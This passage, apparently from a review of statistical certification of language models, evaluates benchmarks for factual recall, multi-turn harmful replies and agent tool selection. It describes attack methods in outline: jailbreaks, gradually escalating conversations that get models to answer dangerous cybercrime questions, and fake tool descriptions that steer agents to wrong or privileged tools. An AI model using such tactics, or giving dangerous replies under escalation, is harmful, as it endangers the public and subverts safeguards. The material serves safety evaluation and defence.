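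1. The sampler draws a drug, propranolol. It then draws a disease that the drug treats, high blood pressure, and a disease that rules the drug out, asthma.
2. It picks one of at least five wordings for the question, such as "Which drug treats high blood pressure but should not be used with asthma?"
3. PrimeKG has no articles, so a template turns each edge into a sentence. The prompt states that propranolol is indicated for high blood pressure and contraindicated for asthma.
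4. In the distractor setting, the prompt also states that lisinopril is indicated for high blood pressure. Lisinopril fits half of the question.
5. The program lists propranolol, lisinopril and several other drugs as numbered options in random order. It leaves out any other drug that the graph shows as fitting both conditions.
6. Two solved examples and an instruction to begin with "correct answer:" and the option number complete the prompt.
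7. The checker searches the response for that phrase followed by the right number. If propranolol is option 3 and the model answers "correct answer: 3", the draw is a success.

### Results by model and type of noise

Each certificate used 250 draws and a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, and took 10 to 20 minutes. With 250 draws, the lower bound can't exceed 98.5%, even if every answer is correct. The table gives the bounds on the success rate, in percent, averaged over the certificates for each graph. As before, the 95% confidence doesn't apply to these averages.

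| Model | Wikidata5m, plain | Wikidata5m, distractors | PrimeKG, plain | PrimeKG, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89 | 64–75 | 97–100 | 92–98 |
| GPT-4o | 80–89 | 62–74 | 97–100 | 85–95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72–83 | 43–56 | 96–99 | 89–96 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 54–66 | 33–45 | 93–98 | 75–85 |
| Llama (11B) | 50–63 | 33–45 | 91–97 | 84–92 |
| Phi-3 (3B) | 50–61 | 32–45 | 85–92 | 70–81 |
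| Llama (3B) | 43–55 | 27–39 | 80–89 | 70–80 |
| Llama (1B) | 30–41 | 22–33 | 43–56 | 39–52 |

Distractors hurt performance most on Wikidata5m, where Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost 30 points. The upper bounds with distractors were below the lower bounds without them for 11 of the 13 model versions tested on Wikidata5m (the eight in the table and compressed copies of the five smallest). On PrimeKG this was clearly true of only four, though Chaudhary and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent. Placing the distractors near the end, near the start or evenly along the path made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5 Flash.

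Synonyms seem to matter much less. Chaudhary and colleagues also measured each model's accuracy on fixed questions with one name per entity, no shuffling and no distractors. Of these 26 scores, one per model version and graph, 25 lie within the average bounds for the plain setting, which varies the names. The remaining score, for the compressed Llama (3B) on PrimeKG, is one point above the upper bound.

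The bounds also depend on the instructions in the prompt. When Chaudhary and colleagues told Phi-3 (3B) to reason step by step, its average bounds on plain Wikidata5m questions rose from 34–46% to 45–57%. But their table gives 50–61% for the same model and setting without that instruction, so the comparison probably used an earlier set of prompts.

### When intervals justify a ranking

Chaudhary and colleagues claim the "first formal performance hierarchies" among these models. They rank model A above model B when A's lower bound is higher than B's upper bound. This rule is sound for a single certificate on each model. If A is no better than B, the rule can rank A higher only when A's lower bound is above A's true rate or B's upper bound is below B's true rate. Each error has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the chance of a false ranking is at most 5%. For two equally good models, the chance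 is well under 1%.

Because the rule is so strict, overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. Suppose A answers 220 of 250 questions correctly and B answers 200. A's interval starts at 83% and B's ends at 85%, so they overlap and we can't rank the models by this rule. But an approximate 95% interval for the difference between their success rates runs from about 2 to 14 points, which is evidence that A is better.

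Testing two models on the same sampled prompts makes the comparison more precise, because only the prompts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. If these prompts make up a share d of the n sampled, the standard error of the difference is at most √(d/n). With 1,000 prompts and d = 10%, that is 1 percentage point, compared with 1.8 points for two models that each score 80% on separate samples of 1,000. Paired samples can still be too small to detect a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares two methods of compressing models, GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In three of four comparisons, the average gap was at most 1.25 standard errors, too small to distinguish from zero.

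The hierarchies also rest on averages, which need a different calculation. The 50 Wikidata5m certificates for one model and setting contain 12,500 answers in total. Hoeffding's inequality, which allows the success rate to differ between starting nodes, gives an interval of about ±1.2 points for the average rate over those 50 nodes. The averaged Clopper–Pearson intervals are about five times as wide. Chaudhary and colleagues say that the overlap between the intervals for Phi-3 (14B) and Llama (11B) in the plain setting prevents an incorrect comparison. However, the midpoints of these intervals on Wikidata5m are about 3.5 points apart, so pooling the answers would probably put Phi-3 ahead on average, though it would not show that Phi-3 is ahead for every starting node.

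Some of the published rankings don't meet the group's own rule:

- The 2024 version reported that Mistral-7B did worse than the Llama and Vicuna models. Its average bounds were 47–57%, and the best model's were 55–65%, so the intervals overlap.
- The 2025 version gives Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama (11B) as a pair that the rule separates in every setting. On PrimeKG, Gemini's printed lower bounds (97% and 92%) only equal the upper bounds of the uncompressed Llama.
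- It also concludes that compressing a model's weights to 4 bits reduces its performance. The compressed and uncompressed intervals overlap in all 20 comparisons. The compressed version has the lower bounds in 19 of them, which is reasonable evidence for the conclusion, though it isn't the evidence that the rule requires.

A ranking of all 13 model versions also requires all 13 intervals to hold at once. To guarantee this with 95% confidence, a tester could raise each interval's confidence to 99.6%, which would widen an interval near 50% from about 13 to 19 points. The models may also have received different prompts, because the program shortens the supporting text to fit each model's input limit. A model with a small limit may therefore receive less irrelevant text.

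### What a correct answer shows

A high lower bound on these questions is evidence that the model can find and combine facts in a supplied text, but only weak evidence that it tells the truth in open conversation without one. Every question also has a correct option, so the certificates don't measure whether a model admits that the text doesn't contain the answer. A pharmacy that gives its chatbot a medicine's leaflet would need to know whether the chatbot does this, because customers will ask about things the leaflet leaves out.

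A model may answer correctly without using the text, for example because it learned from its training data that propranolol is dangerous for people with asthma. A tester could measure this by removing the text, or by replacing the drug names with invented ones, and seeing how far the success rate falls. Guessing also raises the score. With five options, as in the solved examples, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 60% on average. Llama (1B) scored 22–33% on Wikidata5m with distractors, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

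Errors in the graph affect the two sets of questions differently. In Wikidata5m, Chaudhary and colleagues keep an edge only if a sentence on one entity's page mentions the other, and assume that this sentence supports the relation. A sentence about a director who turned down a film mentions both without saying who directed it, so a model that reads the text correctly could still be marked wrong. In PrimeKG, the sentences come from the graph itself, so a model that repeats a false medical claim from the text is marked correct.

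Missing edges in either graph can cause mistakes. Nadolol, like propranolol, treats high blood pressure and is dangerous for people with asthma. If PrimeKG lacked the edge between nadolol and asthma, the program could offer nadolol as a wrong option, and the checker would mark that answer wrong when a model chose it.

The answer format also introduces errors. The checker allows for stray spaces and punctuation, but it checks only the option number, so it marks an answer wrong if the right drug appears beside the wrong number. One of the two solved examples for the medical questions, as printed, makes this mistake, giving the answer as "2. entity A" although entity A is option 4. Nobody appears to have measured how often models copy the error.

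### Other bounds on factual errors

Other researchers have bounded a model's hallucination rate, which is how often it makes things up. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) is closest to the Illinois method. It has a model propose actions for responding to a security incident, checks which are hallucinated, and treats the checked actions as independent draws. It uses Hoeffding's inequality instead of the tighter Clopper–Pearson method. With 600 checked actions, the true rate is at most 5 percentage points above the observed one with 95% confidence.

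*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) bounds the hallucination rate among the answers a system accepts during use. The procedure samples answers and tests them as they arrive, and the bound stays valid whenever sampling stops. The procedure can also conclude that no acceptable rate is achievable for a given input. A system could meet such a limit by rejecting most answers, so users also need to know how often it answers. Mohandas shows that accepting only a model's high-confidence answers does not, in general, guarantee a low hallucination rate.

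Several theoretical papers prove bounds without testing any particular model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that a model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate on the simpler task of telling valid responses from invalid ones, minus some correction terms. *Innovation* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions about how facts are distributed, a model that produces statements beyond its training data will very probably hallucinate at a comparable rate, however much data it has seen. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), by contrast, proves that enough training data can push the hallucination probability below any chosen level. Its proof needs the training data to include nearly every input that is likely to occur, and the amount required grows exponentially with input length.

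## Certifying harmful replies in conversations and tool choices by agents

People often talk to a chatbot for many turns, and an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) may take dozens of steps to finish a task. A tester can still use the binomial method by treating the whole conversation or run as one draw. The checker reviews all of it and gives a single mark, usually a failure if any step went wrong.

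As in Lumos programs, the steps within a run can depend on each other as long as one run has no effect on another, but the sample size is the number of runs. Suppose the pharmacy tests 60 conversations of five questions each, and the chatbot never states a dose. The 300 replies come from only 60 independent draws, so the 95% upper bound on the share of conversations in which it states a dose is 4.9%. Treating the replies as 300 independent draws would give a bound of 1%.

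Keeping runs independent takes more care with agents than with single prompts. If the pharmacy's agent can place orders, each run reduces the stock available in the next, so the tester has to restore the database every time. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, the tester has to erase them. A simulated attacker must also start each run with no memory of earlier ones, because learning from them would make later runs more likely to fail.

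### Conversations as walks over a graph of questions

C3LLM, Wang and colleagues' tool for certifying dangerous replies, covers 28 scenarios about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. Each scenario has one dangerous request that a model should refuse. Three language models each named ten people or books connected with the request and wrote five milder questions about each name. Wang and colleagues then removed duplicates and randomly kept 20 names, which left 100 questions per scenario.

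These questions are the nodes of a graph. A small model computes an embedding for each question, and C3LLM joins two questions if the similarity of their embeddings is between 0.4 and 0.8. These limits exclude pairs that are unrelated or nearly identical.

Each conversation has five questions, which C3LLM picks by a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. If the current question has eight neighbours and the sampler treats them equally, each has a 1 in 8 chance of coming next, whatever the earlier questions were. Only the questions follow this rule. The model's replies can depend on the whole conversation. Wang and colleagues used four samplers:

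- *Random node with jailbreak* ignores the edges and picks from all 100 questions. It adds a jailbreak before each question with probability 20%.
- *Graph path* moves along the edges, with equal probability for each neighbour.
- *Graph path with a harmful target* also follows the edges, but the last question must closely resemble the dangerous request.
- *Adaptive with rejection* reacts to the model's replies. After an answer, it favours neighbours closer to the dangerous request, and after a refusal it favours milder ones. Favoured neighbours get a weight of 2.5 and the others a weight of 1, so three favoured neighbours among eight have a combined probability of 7.5/12.5, or 60%.

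C3LLM draws 50 conversations for each pairing of scenario and sampler, and GPT-4o judges whether the model produced a catastrophic reply in each one. C3LLM then computes a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a catastrophic reply. This gives 272 certificates from 13,600 conversations per model.

### Bounds for six models

The table gives the median lower and upper bounds on the rate of catastrophic conversations across the 40 cybercrime scenarios, in percent.

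| Model | Random node with jailbreak | Graph path | Graph path, harmful target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94 | 47–75 | 54–81 | 54–81 |
| Mistral Large | 65–89 | 40–69 | 53–81 | 57–83 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 37–66 | 26–55 | 43–72 | 39–68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31 | 23–51 | 31–60 | 32–61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21 | 12–37 | 20–47 | 20–47 |
| Nova Premier | 0–7 | 0–11 | 0–11 | 0–7 |

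The chemical and biological scenarios gave lower rates for most models. Claude's median interval there was 0–11% with every sampler, while DeepSeek and Mistral reached 55–82% with jailbreaks. As with the earlier averages, the 95% confidence doesn't apply to these medians. About seven of a model's 272 lower bounds could be too high by chance.

Jailbreaks worked best on the models that were already weakest. For Claude and gpt-oss, conversations that moved through related questions were more dangerous than jailbreaks. This comparison slightly understates the effect of jailbreaks, because each question had only a 20% chance of including one, so about a third of the jailbreak conversations contained none. Forcing a harmful final question raised the risk in 9 of the 12 comparisons across models and subjects, made no difference in two, and lowered the bounds for gpt-oss on chemical and biological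 questions, although Wang and colleagues report that it "consistently" raises the risk.

The printed conversations show why a tester can't judge the turns one at a time. Some models refused a question on its own but answered it after a few other questions, even ones with little connection to it. In other cases, a model answered a question vaguely when it was asked alone but gave a specific, dangerous answer when earlier turns made the subject clear. In a test on one scenario, lengthening the conversation from one question to nine generally raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude.

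To compare C3LLM with ordinary testing, Wang and colleagues sent each of the 100 questions to the models separately. For DeepSeek, the certified lower bound was more than 5 percentage points above the harm rate from this test in 157 of 160 cybercrime certificates. But a five-question conversation gives a model five chances to fail. If each question independently had a 10% chance of a harmful reply, 41% of conversations would contain one. Wang and colleagues say that the baselines are not directly comparable. Their other baseline, 20 fixed five-question conversations per scenario, is a fairer test. The lower bound certified from random sampling exceeded its harm rate by more than 5 points in only 22 of DeepSeek's 160 certificates, 38 of Mistral's and none of Nova Premier's.

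### Evidence of danger and evidence of safety

A single confirmed dangerous reply proves that a model can produce one, and a lower bound on the probability of such replies shows how easily it does so. DeepSeek's 72% means that in the typical cybercrime scenario, someone who strings together questions from the list, sometimes with a known jailbreak, will usually get a dangerous reply. The figure doesn't mean that ordinary users get dangerous replies that often, since few of them hold conversations like these. It is still evidence of danger even if the graph doesn't resemble normal use, because anyone could type the questions.

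Upper bounds are much weaker evidence of safety. Nova Premier had no catastrophic replies in the typical cybercrime scenario with two of the samplers, which gives an upper bound of 7%. That bound covers only five-question conversations built from 100 questions, all written by language models, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who uses other questions, more turns or another language. Nova's interval also includes a rate of 5%, or one dangerous reply in every 20 conversations. Harmful replies rarer than about 1 in 50 will usually not appear in a sample of this size. Amazon makes Nova Premier, and its researchers co-wrote the paper, so independent replication would make the result more convincing.

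The judge's errors can invalidate the upper bounds only by missing failures, and the lower bounds only by flagging harmless conversations. Wang and colleagues report no check of GPT-4o's verdicts against human labels. If GPT-4o flagged 14% of harmless conversations, the rate at which the judge in *SARSteer* flagged good responses, correcting for this would reduce DeepSeek's lower bound from 72% to about 67%, which is still very high. Claude's would fall from 20% to about 7%, and gpt-oss's with jailbreaks would fall from 9% to zero.

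### Guarantees built from single turns

Other researchers certify each turn and combine the results. If a model stays safe on the next turn with probability at least p, whatever came before, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. This product shrinks quickly:

| Safe per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
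| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 7.7% |

The per-turn guarantee must hold after every possible conversation, so an average over turns isn't enough for this calculation. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making models safer over several turns, distinguishes the average unsafe rate per turn from the share of conversations in which an attack succeeds. Suppose 1% of turns are unsafe on average in conversations of ten turns. The share of conversations that fail can then range from 1%, if every turn in the affected conversations is unsafe, to 10%, if no conversation contains more than one unsafe turn. The upper figure follows from the union bound, which *TRACE* also uses and under which the probability that at least one turn is unsafe is at most the sum of the probabilities for each turn. A tester who labels whole conversations measures the failure rate directly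 and doesn't need to know how the unsafe turns cluster.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, tried to make the product shrink more slowly. Their opponent chooses each message after seeing the state of the conversation, but can change a reference message by at most five characters. They cluster conversations by meaning and estimate the probabilities of staying safe within a cluster and while moving to another. Their bound multiplies these probabilities along the worst route through the clusters. In one of their examples, the bound for 20 turns is 24%, compared with 12% for the plain product.

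Liu and colleagues also use a property called safety persistence. A turn satisfies it if the conversation stays safe and keeps at least a set fraction of its previous distance from the unsafe region. If every turn does so with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe for k turns with probability at least β^k. This bound is never better than p^k, where p is the worst-case probability of staying safe for one turn, because every turn that satisfies safety persistence also stays safe. The paper presents β^k as an improvement when β is larger than p, but its own definitions rule that out. Its estimates for LLaMA-2 were 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, a difference well within the error of samples of 100.

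Their best figures come from a formula that combines persistence with the clusters, and it has a similar problem. The formula equals the cluster bound multiplied by β at least once for every move between clusters, so it can never exceed the cluster bound. Yet for LLaMA-2 over five turns, they report 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for the clusters alone. The plain product, 0.29, is soundly derived, but its p should be the worst value over every safe state of a conversation, and 100 samples per cluster can't rule out a worse state.

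For GPT-4o over five turns, the plain product is 0.44 and the combined figure is 0.55. Liu and colleagues also tested the model with conversations that escalate gradually from harmless requests, and it stayed safe in 78 of 100. Treating each conversation as one draw gives a 95% lower bound of about 70% on the safe rate. That bound applies only to the kind of escalating conversation they sampled. The per-turn guarantee is meant to cover every opponent who makes small character edits, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't extend to gradual escalation. They also state that all their measured rates have 95% intervals within 5 points either way, but with 100 conversations, a measured rate of 55% has an interval from 45% to 65%.

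### An agent choosing between tools

For agents, the Illinois group has certified one recurring decision, the choice of a tool. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) study agents that pick from a large collection of tools. A search program, the retriever, shortlists the ten tools whose names and descriptions best match the user's request, and the language model chooses one of them. In open registries, where anyone can publish a tool, an attacker can influence the choice by writing a misleading description. The group's software for certifying tool selection has been called ToolCert, CATS and, in the latest version, LLMCert-T.

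One trial in LLMCert-T works as follows:

1. The sampler draws a user request, one of five wordings of it, and a short story around it.
2. A language model acting as the attacker writes five fake tools, and a program makes them look more credible, for example by copying the input format of a real tool.
3. The retriever builds its shortlist from 300 real tools plus the fakes, and the agent chooses.
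4. A judge decides whether the chosen tool does what the user asked. If not, the trial ends as a failure.
5. Otherwise, the attacker sees which tool the agent chose and writes five new fakes to replace the old ones.

The agent passes only if it chooses well in all ten rounds. Each test has 1,000 trials and reports a one-sided 95% upper bound on the agent's success rate, so a low bound is evidence of a weak agent. The attacker starts over in each trial, and no information carries over. Comparing the five batches of 200 trials gives a rough check on independence. For fake tools that look authoritative, the batch success rates ranged from 13% to 21%, about the spread that independent trials would produce.

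The table gives the upper bounds for Llama-3.1 (8B) as the agent, with Gemma-3 (4B) as the attacker. The last column shows the best result among five defences, which included removing near-duplicate tools and flagging suspicious descriptions.

| Fake tools | One round | Ten rounds | Ten rounds, best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look authoritative but can't do the task | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Nearly copy the right tool, to push it off the shortlist | 55% | 20% | 45% |
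| Ask for administrator rights | 77% | 65% | 82% |
| Carry warnings that provoke a refusal | 79% | 73% | 88% |
| Do a related but different task | – | 75% | 80% |

Part of the problem is that fake tools can push suitable ones off the shortlist. Near-copies had displaced every suitable tool in 89% of trials by the tenth round. But the agent also chose badly when a suitable tool was available. When Yeon and colleagues forced a correct tool onto every shortlist in trials with authoritative-looking fakes, the upper bound rose only to 43%.

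Yeon and colleagues compare the ten-round figures with the agents' accuracy on one choice without fake tools, which was 71–77%. A fairer baseline would also cover ten rounds, because ten correct choices in a row are harder than one even without an attacker. An agent that chose correctly 77% of the time would get all ten right only 7% of the time if its choices were independent. Its choices for the same request are probably closely related, so the true figure is likely higher, but separating the attacker's effect requires a ten-round test on the original tools. The one-round result is fair evidence. With authoritative-looking fakes the success rate was at most 50%, and without fakes every agent's lower bound was at least 69%. The drops for the last two kinds of fake tool are less certain. Yeon and colleagues claim a gap for all five kinds, but their appendix describes almost no average gap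 for warnings and no consistent one for related tasks.

They also conclude that most of the gap comes from showing the attacker the agent's last choice, but their comparison doesn't support this for the two strongest attacks. With authoritative-looking fakes, the bound falls from 81% to 37% without this feedback and to 20% with it. With near-copies, it falls from 81% to 24% without the feedback and to 20% with it.

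The judge agreed with human reviewers on 186 of 200 outcomes. Yeon and colleagues corrected the bounds for bad choices that the judge had passed, which lowered the bound for authoritative-looking fakes from 20% to 18%. But the opposite mistake, marking a good choice as a failure, would undermine a claim that success is rare. Reviewers found one such mistake among 40 outcomes for these fakes. At that rate, the bound would rise to about 23%, which would not change the main conclusion.

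### Whether one simulated opponent is the worst case

The ICLR version, *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks* (CATS), reported a lower bound on accuracy and presented it as a formal measure of worst-case performance. The bound can't measure worst-case performance because it holds only for the attacker used, and a better attacker could push the agent's success rate below it. The lower bounds were also close to zero, and a lower bound of zero is compatible with any success rate.

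The latest version reports upper bounds on the agent's success rate and no longer describes them as worst-case performance. If an agent succeeds at most 20% of the time against one attacker, it also succeeds at most 20% of the time against the best attacker, provided the best attacker could use the first one's method. Stronger attackers can only lower the number, as Yeon and colleagues acknowledge when discussing the paper's limits. In their own experiments, doubling the number of fake tools to ten per round reduced the bound for authoritative-looking fakes from 20% to 9%.

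This reasoning doesn't extend to defences. Removing near-duplicates raised the upper bound against near-copies from 20% to 45%, but the bound fell to 24% when the attacker took this defence into account. To show that a defence works, a company needs a high lower bound on success, which would hold only for the attackers in the test.

The results are also limited to small agents, as the four main models have between 4 and 14 billion parameters. The only larger commercial model, Gemini-2.5 Flash, was tested on fake tools written to fool other models, and its upper bounds were between 40% and 55%. An attacker who wrote tools to fool Gemini might do better, but Yeon and colleagues did not test this.

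## Failures too rare for ordinary sampling

Samples of 50 to 1,000 draws reveal only failures that happen fairly often. Certifying a failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would still fail about a thousand times daily. Researchers have developed several methods that need far fewer draws, some of which look for rare prompts and others for rare responses to a single prompt.

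### Two chatbots with the same failure rate

Each test run involves two random draws: the sampler draws a prompt x, and the model draws a response. The failure rate, Σ Δ(x) · f(x), is the average of the per-prompt failure probabilities f(x), weighted by the probability Δ(x) of drawing each prompt, so very different models can have the same rate.

Suppose the pharmacy compares two chatbots on its 20,000 prompts. Chatbot A has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. Chatbot B always fails on 200 of the prompts and never fails on the rest.

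| Event | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| One response to a random prompt fails | 1% | 1% |
| At least one of 100 responses to the same random prompt fails | 63% | 1% |
| Both of two responses to the same random prompt fail | 0.01% | 1% |

A tester who collects one response per prompt will give both chatbots the same certificate, but users will have different experiences. A customer who gets a bad answer from chatbot A can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one, whereas asking chatbot B again never helps. Someone who wants a bad answer can get one from chatbot A by repeating any prompt a few hundred times, but with chatbot B they have to find one of the 200 bad prompts. The pharmacy could block those prompts for chatbot B, but blocking prompts would do nothing for chatbot A.

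The tester can tell chatbots A and B apart with little extra computation by running each failed prompt another 20 times. Chatbot A will usually pass all 20, and chatbot B will fail all 20.

Real models fall between these extremes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they collected one response by always taking the most probable token, and 10,000 randomly sampled responses. The table gives the share of requests for which a judge model marked at least one response as harmful.

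| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If it flags one harmless response in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless responses. The effect can't be large for every model, though. For 82% of the requests, the judge flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 responses, so it rarely flags a plain refusal.

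### What each method needs and gives

| Method | What it looks for | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search from the most probable responses (BEAVER) | Failing responses to one prompt | Next-token probabilities | Lower and upper bounds that hold with certainty |
| Search guided towards harm | Failing responses to one prompt | Probabilities and internal activations | Lower bound that holds with certainty |
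| Importance sampling | Failing responses to one prompt | Model weights, in published versions | Estimate |
| Extreme-value forecast | Prompts with a high failure probability | A failure probability for each test prompt | Estimate |
| Staged sampling of prompts | Prompts with extreme responses | Responses only | Estimate |

### BEAVER's search

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate BEAVER with an invented model that is asked to list the files in a folder and replies with a computer command. The checker flags dangerous commands, such as one that deletes files.

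1. BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of the first token. These are 0.60 for "ls" (the normal command for listing files), 0.15 for "echo", 0.12 for "rm" (which deletes files) and 0.13 for three others combined.
2. It extends the most probable option by running the model again. The 0.60 for "ls" splits into 0.36 for "ls -la", 0.18 for stopping at "ls" and 0.06 for "ls -R".
3. It keeps taking the most probable unresolved item. If this is a partial response, BEAVER runs the model to extend it. If it is a complete response, BEAVER sends it to the checker.
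4. It stops when every unresolved item has a probability below a chosen tolerance, here 0.08.

After eight runs of the model, the checker has passed three responses with a total probability of 0.58 and flagged one with a probability of 0.09. The other 0.33 is unresolved. The failure probability is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42, where the upper bound assumes that every unresolved response is a failure. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one partial response per run can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs.

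The bounds apply only to this prompt, to responses up to a fixed length, and to a model that samples tokens from its unmodified probabilities. The checker must also give the same verdict every time it checks the same response. A company can use BEAVER on its own closed model, but outsiders usually can't, because they don't have the next-token probabilities.

### How many prompts are risky

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of failure: revealing an email address from the Enron collection, writing insecure code and writing toxic text. For each kind, they drew 300 prompts from a distribution that combines ordinary test requests with random adversarial instructions. They call a prompt risky if its failure probability is above 10% and safe otherwise. BEAVER leaves a prompt unclassified if its bounds don't show whether the prompt is risky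 or safe.

The number of prompts that BEAVER labels risky follows a binomial distribution, so a Clopper–Pearson interval gives bounds on the share of such prompts in the whole distribution. These are the 95% intervals, in percent:

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8 | 29.0–40.0 | 13.8–22.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1 | 33.4–44.8 | 90.3–96.1 |
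| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7 | 34.4–45.8 | 83.0–90.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1 | 27.1–37.9 | 25.8–36.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1 | 45.9–57.4 | 89.5–95.6 |

Wadhwa and colleagues claim in their introduction that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts are risky for every model on every task. Their results support this only for email addresses, since the lowest lower bounds are 27.1% for insecure code and 13.8% for toxic text.

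In the email test, each prompt shows the model five real addresses from the same domain and asks for a sixth. The checker flags any address on a list of 3,294, whether or not it belongs to the person named. A model could therefore fail by guessing an address from the pattern or by repeating one of the five if it is on the list, and either is a weaker kind of leak than recalling a private address from training.

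BEAVER counts open prompts as not risky, so the true share of risky prompts could be above the upper bounds of the intervals. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, BEAVER labelled 54 prompts risky, 142 safe and 104 open. If all the open prompts were risky, the upper bound would be about 58% instead of 22.8%.

### The comparison with sampling

Across the five models, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts risky for toxic text as a sampling verifier did, with 4.4 times fewer model runs. For insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many with 1.5 times fewer runs. For email addresses, the two methods gave almost identical results, but BEAVER needed about 13 times fewer runs.

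The sampling verifier in this comparison draws responses at random but counts only the probabilities of the distinct responses it has seen. Its bounds therefore also hold with certainty, unlike those of ordinary sampling certificates. This method is very slow at measuring a common failure that can be worded in thousands of ways. If a prompt produces toxic text half the time, each toxic response may still have a tiny probability, and the verifier has to collect a great many before their total probability reaches 10%.

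A Clopper–Pearson bound would classify such prompts quickly. Five failures in 20 responses show, with 95% confidence, that a prompt fails more than 10% of the time. Twenty responses of at most 32 tokens take at most 640 runs of the model, and BEAVER used 538 on average for toxic text. Gemma-3-12B's average toxic share was at least 68%, and a prompt near that average would almost always produce at least five failures in 20. The 7.6 therefore measures the advantage over other methods that give certainty. The advantage over an ordinary confidence interval is probably much smaller, though a tester who used one would mislabel some prompts.

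BEAVER can prove that a prompt fails often, but a sample is usually better evidence that a prompt rarely fails. BEAVER's upper bound on the failure probability can't be lower than the unresolved probability. When Wadhwa and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on writing code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 increased the number of model runs per prompt from about 220 to about 6,100, but the average unresolved probability fell only from 39% to 15%. By comparison, sampling 300 responses of 32 tokens would take up to 9,600 runs and, if none failed, give an upper bound of 1% with 95% confidence.

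Long responses make the search harder because the number of likely partial responses keeps growing. This especially affects reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains per prompt and used BEAVER only on the answers. For one model, 9 of 10 coding prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. The per-prompt probability averages over this variation, just as the overall failure rate averages over variation between prompts.

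### Proving that harm is possible

Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree of possible responses to one prompt, but for harmful ones. Their search favours probable partial responses whose activations resemble those of known harmful replies. When a checker flags a partial response as harmful, the search adds that response's probability to a running total. This requires that the checker also flag every continuation of a response it flags.

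The total is always a valid lower bound on the probability of harm because it includes only responses that the checker has flagged. If the activations are a poor guide, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still correct. The method gives no upper bound, so it can never show that a prompt is safe.

Nazeri and colleagues tested four harmful requests with a budget of 1,000 tokens each. Ordinary sampling found no harm, so the Clopper–Pearson lower bounds were all zero. The upper bounds ranged from 4% to 28%, which implies that the budget allowed only 11 to 95 sampled responses. The guided search found harmful responses in nearly every setting, but its lower bounds varied widely. On one request to Llama-3.2 (3B), the bound reached 1.3 in a million, which would matter in a widely used service. For Phi-4, the bounds ranged from zero to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. At ten billion attempts a day,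 a failure with that highest probability would occur about once in nine years. Since these are lower bounds, the true probabilities could be much higher.

In three of the four tests, the checker searched for any of three keywords. It would count a response as harmful even if the keyword appeared in a warning, so the bounds reflect whether those words appear more than whether the answer is useful.

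Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. It certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did in all four comparisons, for example 20 against BEAVER's 47 for Gemma-3-12B on toxic text. But this test used the 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to find harm with a tiny probability, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better for that purpose.

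### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a small failure probability by drawing responses from a different model that fails more often. The tester then corrects for the change. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and Q(y) the probability that the modified model does. If the tester draws k responses from the modified model, the estimate is

(1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ),

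where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is the weight of a response. Failures that the modified model makes more common get a weight below 1.

Suppose the original model has only one failing reply, which it gives 0.01% of the time, and the modified model gives that reply 10% of the time. Each failure then has a weight of 0.01% / 10%, or 0.001. In 500 draws from the modified model, the tester sees about 50 failures and estimates the original model's failure rate as 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. The typical error is about 13% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need more than 500,000 draws for the same precision.

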